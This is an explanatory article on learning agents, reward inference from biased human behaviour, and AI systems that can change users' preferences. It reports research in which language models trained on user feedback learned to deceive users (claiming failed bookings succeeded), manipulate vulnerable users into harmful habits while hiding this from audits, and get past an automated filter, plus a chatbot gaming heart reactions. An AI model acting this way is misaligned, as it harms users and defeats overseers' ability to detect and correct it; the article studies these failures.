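If some option reliably yields at least a certain reward, and the agent has enough computing power to identify that option, the agent will earn at least that much on average in the long run. The same holds for options whose rewards are predictable only on average. Suppose one option gives a reward equal to a very remote binary digit of $\pi$ and another gives 0.6. Standard decision theory recommends calculating the digit, which may be impossible in practice. If nothing the agent can compute predicts such digits, it learns to value them at 0.5 and takes the 0.6. In the same way, an agent can learn what to expect on average from an opponent whose program is too slow to simulate.

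When two of these agents play each other, each is guaranteed in the long run only the most it could secure with a fixed move against the worst response. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2 and 1, that is 1, the payoff for mutual defection. But Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any outcome that gives both players more than this minimum, including mutual cooperation, some pair of agents comes arbitrarily close to it. For example, if both agents test defection in the same rounds, each finds that it earns only 1 and can go back to cooperating. The theorem shows only that such pairs exist, so a designer cannot infer from it that two particular agents will cooperate.

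The agent also does not plan, because it considers only the reward of the current decision. In the notification example, an attention-grabbing message earns more reward than a plain one that day, even when it loses more reward later. A hypothesis can recommend the attention-grabbing message and always predict its same-day reward correctly, so the agent ends up sending such messages almost every day. Making each decision cover several months could help, but it would slow learning, as with the batches described earlier.

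Finally, the guarantees hold only in the limit and don't bound the harm done by testing. Suppose a hypothesis recommends pulling out in front of a lorry and predicts a reward of 1. As long as the car's own estimate stays below 1, it has to test this recommendation again and again. A designer can remove the option beforehand, for instance with a shield, but that requires a model of what the lorry might do.

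## What if the changing agents are the humans being served?

The drivers in the earlier examples could make a car's reward harder to earn, but they did not determine what counted as a reward. For an assistant, the user's reactions are part of the environment, and the user's preferences are also the standard for judging the assistant. The assistant can change both. If it sends attention-grabbing messages for a year, the user may come to enjoy them and rate it highly, even though they would have rejected it at the start.

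An agent that serves people has to infer what they want from choices that are often mistaken. Even if it did this perfectly, its designers would still have to decide which wishes count when a person's wishes change.

### When a bad habit looks like a preference

Most methods for inferring preferences from behaviour assume that people are noisily rational. Under this assumption, a person picks option $a$ with a probability proportional to $e^{Q(a)}$, where $Q(a)$ is the option's value to that person, so mistakes are random and serious ones are rare.

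Suppose each evening a person either watches videos, which are worth 1 immediately, or practises a language, which is worth 3 but only ten days later. On reflection, the person would discount the future by 1% a day, but in the moment they discount it by 20%. Practice therefore feels worth $3 \times 0.8^{10} \approx 0.32$, and they choose it on about 34% of evenings.

An assistant that assumes noisy rationality and a discount of 1% explains the same 34% by concluding that practice is worth about 0.36, or about 0.32 today ($0.36 \times 0.99^{10} \approx 0.32$). By the person's own considered standard, practice is worth 2.7 today and videos are worth 1. The assistant infers that videos are worth more and fills the evenings with them.

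With more evenings of data, the assistant becomes more confident in the wrong number. Designers often recommend that an agent stay uncertain about the reward. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) supports this for questions the data leave open, but points out that it doesn't help when the feedback is systematically biased.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) measured in simulations how much this error harms inference. In one simulation, a short-sighted walker noticed only the rewards within a few steps and headed for a small one nearby instead of a larger one farther away. A noisily rational walker would take that route only if the distant reward were not much larger, so a learner that assumed the walker was noisily rational undervalued the distant reward. Some biases even made preferences easier to infer, provided that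 the learner had the correct model of the bias. Using the wrong model of the person harmed inference far more than differences between biases did.

Direct feedback has similar flaws. In one of Dragan's examples, someone asks for a table at a full restaurant, and the assistant hacks the booking system and replaces another guest's name with theirs. The person sees a reservation and gives a thumbs up. They might also give one if the assistant talked them into eating elsewhere without saying the restaurant was full. A person with an addiction may reward an assistant for encouraging it at the time and still want to quit.

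A large language model may well have learned that people would object to the hacked booking. Dragan argues that the hard part is turning this knowledge into a training objective. Developers could ask the model what people want, but its answer to a moral question can flip when they ask for just a yes or no instead of an explanation.

### How accurate does the human model have to be?

No model of human choice will be exact, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging and one encouraging result about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

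The discouraging result applies when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, there is a possible human who differs arbitrarily little from the model in every situation, and for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones, yet the inferred reward is badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards. The proof constructs this human by changing the model's probabilities only at the recorded actions. For example, a narrow spike at a recorded steering angle of exactly 12.37 degrees carries almost no probability, so the human stays close to the model, but the spike can still distort the inference, which depends only on the recorded angles.

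Real people are unlikely to be so inconvenient. The encouraging result assumes that behaviour varies smoothly with the reward in a particular way, called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if a higher reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, an even higher one can't win them back to vanilla. Let $\theta^*$ be the true reward parameters and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones, and let $\pi^*$ be the person's real behaviour and $\tilde\pi$ the assumed model. Then

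$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big],$$

where $c$ measures how strongly the assumption holds and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Halving the divergence halves the bound.

Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that short-sightedness can cause, but the bound is more useful for its direction than for its size. With the discounts and rewards of the language example, their formula allows a divergence of up to 1,140, while the actual divergence is 0.66. They also found a simple navigation problem in which the smoothness assumption fails.

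Their experiments support the optimistic reading. In three grid worlds, simulated walkers could settle at a nearby waypoint or risk a longer route to a better goal. The error in the inferred reward grew with the walkers' short-sightedness, without sudden jumps. The researchers then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before reaching the pad. They trained a network to imitate these players and moved the assumed model step by step from near-perfect play towards the imitation. The inferred position of the landing pad improved steadily along the way. This steady improvement is the informative result, since the error had to disappear at the end, when the assumed model was the policy under study.

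### What behaviour alone can't reveal

The assistant in the language example could discover its mistake by varying the delay. If the benefit of practice came after one day, the person would choose practice 80% of the time, while the assistant's model predicts 34%. With enough such tests, the assistant could learn that the person acts on a discount of 20% a day.

But the tests don't show whether that discount is an error. One person may care little about next week and have no regrets, while another may care a great deal but give in to temptation every evening. If their choices match in every situation, no record of those choices can distinguish them, even though they want different things from an assistant.

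Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general version of this in 2018. Behaviour results from a reward and a way of turning rewards into actions, and many combinations of the two produce the same behaviour. A person who stays up late may be perfectly rational and value staying up late, may value going to bed early but reliably do the opposite of what serves them, or may value nothing and stay up out of habit.

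Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that such degenerate accounts are about as simple as any account that fits the behaviour. The true account, which includes human values and biases, is probably more complicated.

The missing information must come from something other than people's choices, such as what they say they regret or what psychologists know about common errors. We must also assume that this information is a guide to what people value. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier study that tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour across many similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

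A grain of truth is therefore less useful here than in the earlier guarantees. A learner whose hypotheses include the true account of a person's behaviour can learn to predict every choice and still be unable to identify which choices were mistakes.

### Whose wishes count when wishes change?

Suppose an agent did know exactly what a person wants at each moment. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask what it should then do if its own actions can change those wants. They extend the usual decision process with a variable $\theta$ for the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition function

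$$T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$$

describes how an action changes both the world and the person, and each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$.

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. In his natural state, Bob rates being shown them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates being shown more at +100. If the system then leaves him alone, he returns to his natural state. No policy is best by both standards, because the natural Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe them, and the conspiracy theorist wants it always to show them.

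A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them gets a total of $-100 + 100(H-1)$ over $H$ steps of influence. This total is zero for two steps and positive for three or more, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. Recommender systems trained on accumulated clicks are similar.

A second example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, has the opposite problem. In it, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life. A system that follows his original wishes pushes him into that life and keeps him there, even though he rates every step at −10 once he is a poet.

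Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives on such cases:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Converts Bob if it looks three steps ahead |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts Bob even with a single step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks in early wishes, and makes Derek miserable |
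| Natural-shift reward | The person as they would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people develop further, and still pushes Derek |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, with no influence allowed | Often leaves little but inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, with no regard to later steps | Allows clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen by the designers | Someone has to choose it, and the system may still change the person |
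| ParetoUD | Every version of the person that could arise | Often leaves only inaction |

The last of these and the constrained objective are their own proposals. The last one accepts a policy only if every possible version of the person finds it at least as good as doing nothing. Among those policies, it looks for one that can't be improved for any version without making another worse off. This would allow a tutor to change a student's tastes if the student approved both before and after. It permits nothing in Bob's case, because his natural self objects to the first step.

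Ordinary training on human ratings resembles the final-reward objective because people rate an answer after it has affected them. If the answer flatters them or hides a problem, that influences their rating.

The analysis assumes complete knowledge of the person's possible states and how every action would change them. The failures it finds therefore don't come from misspecification, and neither a better world model nor a weaker assumption about the hypothesis class would remove them. The examples are tiny and the ratings invented, so they show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. Bob's case is still hard to dismiss as a quirk of the numbers, because Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result. In a class of problems where one irreversible change of preferences is possible, if the change raises the average reward the system can obtain, causing it is always optimal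 over a long enough horizon.

A less strict option is to cap influence rather than ban it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences compared with a baseline policy. Suppose a person would, by June, choose news over videos 40% of the time without an assistant and 30% of the time with it. A cap of five percentage points would rule this assistant out. The cap doesn't distinguish good influence from bad, so it would also rule out a tutor that raised the figure from 40% to 50%. The designers still have to choose the baseline.

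*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from single users to whole populations, where norms drift and people influence each other. A baseline is harder to define for a population because even a person without an assistant talks to people who have one.

### What happens when developers train on user feedback?

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a simple learner discovers harmful ways to influence users without being told to. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its responses. Training then reinforced the responses with the best ratings and discouraged those with the worst. The learner did not plan with a model of the users.

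The researchers built four kinds of conversation with nearly 130,000 openings. Some simulated users wanted encouragement for a harmful habit, and others were unsure whether to try something harmful. Some asked political questions. The rest wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool always failed and they couldn't see the failure.

Within a few rounds of training, the model encouraged drug use and violence, agreed with extreme political views, and left out the risks of harmful choices. It also told users that failed bookings had succeeded. Every user in these tests rewarded such behaviour, which is unrealistic. In another test, only 2% of users in the therapy-like conversations rewarded it, and their descriptions contained hints that they were gullible or dependent. The model learned to recognize these users and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else sound advice.

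Such targeting is hard to detect. If 2% of users are vulnerable, an auditor who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none of them. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language contain none of the relevant cues, and the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same on these tests as before training.

Two remedies worked poorly. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the total, had little effect on the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores. The other used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, and in the booking task it stopped the lies, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

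Companies have since published results with real users, in milder settings. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chatbot partly on heart reactions, which users gave to about 0.1% of its messages. A separate network learned to predict these reactions, and the researchers varied how much its prediction counted in training. They tested each version on at least a million prompts:

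| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often send a heart when they leave a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye too early, sometimes in several replies in a row. This is clumsy rather than manipulative, but the mechanism is the same as in the simulations. The training favoured whatever came before a heart, whether or not it helped the user.

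*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of chatbots that Meta developed for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, explicitly to raise engagement. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch did so, increasing the amount of use per active user by up to 19.4%. With the twelfth version, the amount of use fell by 2.9%, even though the network that scored its replies gave it an unusually high win rate of 70.7% on real users' conversations. This is much like model exploitation, since training had pushed the chatbot into replies that the scoring network misjudged. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

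Each of these comparisons lasted seven days. As with the attention-grabbing notifications, that is too short to show whether this kind of engagement wears people out.

The best evidence on what users reward comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used an automated tool to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. It looked for cases in which the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, make value judgements for them or script their personal decisions. Distorted beliefs were the most common problem, and the severe form appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

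In a separate set of over 500,000 rated conversations, users gave more thumbs up than average to those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three. Ratings were also above average when users had visibly adopted false beliefs, but well below average when users had sent messages the assistant wrote and then regretted it. So users penalized harm they noticed within the conversation, but not false beliefs they still held.

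These data are observational, so they don't show how the same users would have rated a different answer. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores answers during training. On 360 prompts designed to tempt the assistant, choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers didn't change the share of disempowering answers much. The preference model, which was trained to value helpful, honest and harmless answers, neither reproduced nor corrected the bias in the raw ratings.

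### Learning to work with people

Modelling people can also make an agent more useful to them. Much of the evidence comes from Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare soups in a cramped kitchen and share one score. In 2019, Micah Carroll, Rohin Shah and colleagues compared several ways of training an AI cook. Some cooks practised with copies of themselves, a method called self-play. Others practised with a network trained to imitate recorded human play.

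Artificial cooks trained through self-play worked very well together, but their skill depended on each partner doing what the other expected. When paired with real people, cooks that had practised with a simulated person did better on average than the self-play cooks.

Later work weakened the case for imitating people. In 2021, DJ Strouse and colleagues at DeepMind trained a cook with a varied group of artificial partners, including half-trained ones, and used no human data. It scored higher with real people than cooks trained in self-play or with a model that imitated a person, and people preferred it. In 2024, Yancheng Liang and colleagues trained a network to generate many different partners, which again improved results with real people, whether the network learned from human or artificial play. In 2025, Kunal Jha and colleagues returned to a single self-play partner but trained their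 cooks in a vast number of generated kitchen layouts. These cooks worked better with people than those from earlier methods.

These studies don't compare planning with model-free learning. The cooks that did best in 2019 and 2021 were model-free, and the human models served only as practice partners. The important thing seems to be training with a wide enough variety of partners. A single imitated person represents one hypothesis about how people behave, but a varied group is closer to a set of hypotheses, one of which may resemble the real partner.

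The games are also a favourable case because both players have the same goal, a shared score defines success, and a game ends before either player's preferences change.

### Forecasting influence and planning it

The experiments on user feedback show that an agent can learn to manipulate people without a model of them, which removes one possible argument for model-free learning. The model that Williams and colleagues trained needed only varied responses and a score for each. No part of the training was designed to influence users, so designers looking for an explicit plan to do so might have found nothing.

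A world model that includes the user makes such influence easier to anticipate. It can forecast how a person's choices would develop with and without the assistant, and both the constrained objective and the cap on influence require this forecast. Even a very limited predictor can help. The network that predicted hearts was trained on past reactions. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in real heart reactions, so developers could estimate that effect before releasing a version. Han and colleagues caution that slow outcomes, such as whether users stay, are much harder to predict, and changes in what people want are probably slow too.

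Without a model, a company can still measure the assistant's influence by withholding it from a random group of users and later comparing them with users who had it. This is more reliable than a forecast from a doubtful model. But it reveals the change only after it has happened, and an average over all the users who had the assistant can hide a large effect on 2% of them.

The same forecasts can serve the opposite purpose. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours models that learn each person's preferences, but warns that a model of someone's values, biases and emotional weak points could also find the argument most likely to sway them. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a system trained with simulated user engagement. The paper acknowledges that others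 could use such simulated rewards to optimize for addiction, and gives this as its reason for focusing on long-term satisfaction.

A planner uses its forecasts to pursue the objective its designers set. If they reward engagement and set no limit on influence, a more accurate model of people makes the planner better at manipulating them. If they do set a limit, the planner can stay within it only as far as its forecasts are right, and a search over many plans will favour those whose influence the model underestimates. The limit also has to cover the people the model has the least data on. A model fitted to the average user may correctly predict that a flattering reply does that user little harm, but be wrong about the few people it harms most.

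### Short horizons and human approval

Some researchers would restrict the goals that either kind of agent can pursue. An agent that considers only the next step has no reason to change someone for a later benefit. With a horizon of one or two steps, an agent maximizing real-time reward does no better by converting Bob. This holds whether the agent plans with a model or learns from experience.

But some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces trust later, so only a longer horizon captures the loss. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. *Position* (2026) similarly argues that chatbots score well in short evaluations when they affirm a user's beliefs, even if those beliefs are becoming detached from reality. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, all the harmful behaviour arose in conversations of one or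 two steps. Harm did not increase significantly when they tried up to ten steps, but training was unstable at that length, so this is weak evidence about what would happen with better training methods.

Human approval could supply the foresight that an agent with a short horizon lacks. In 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a method called MONA, in which the agent optimizes one step at a time, but part of its reward is an overseer's judgement of whether the step is a good idea in the long run. An overseer who knows that attention-grabbing messages wear people out can give them a low score immediately, and the agent gains nothing from a long scheme that the overseer doesn't understand. However, the agent also can't discover good long-term plans that the overseer doesn't recognize as good.

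A world model lets people approve outcomes before they happen. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) built a simulator of a car-racing game from recorded drives. A person plays in the simulator, where crashes are harmless, then compares pairs of short clips and gives a reason for each choice. A network learns a reward from these answers, and the car uses that reward to plan on the real track.

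The reasons affect how strongly an answer counts. If the person simply likes one clip better, the training target might be a 75% probability that they prefer it, which corresponds to a reward difference of $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. If the other clip is unsafe, the target is 100%, and the fitted difference keeps growing as training continues. In experiments with real users, adding safety reasons made the car significantly safer in the respects people had named, but sometimes worsened its performance or other aspects of its safety. The method still depends on the simulator, because people can't object to a danger that the clips don't show.

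Approval is a form of human feedback, so the agent can learn to win it by being persuasive. In the booking experiment, the model learned to get past an automated filter, which was a kind of overseer. Williams and colleagues expect paid annotators to be harder to exploit than users, because the model usually has no information about the annotator and can't tailor its answer. A separate overseer is safer for that reason, but also knows less about what the user wants.

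Users who approve each step judge it by the preferences they have at that moment. Suppose an assistant shifts someone's taste by one percentage point a week, and the person would accept any single change of up to two points. They would approve every step, and after a year their taste would have moved by 52 points, which they might have refused at the start. A cap on the total change would stop this after a few weeks, but the designers would have to record the person's original preferences and decide how long those should limit further changes.
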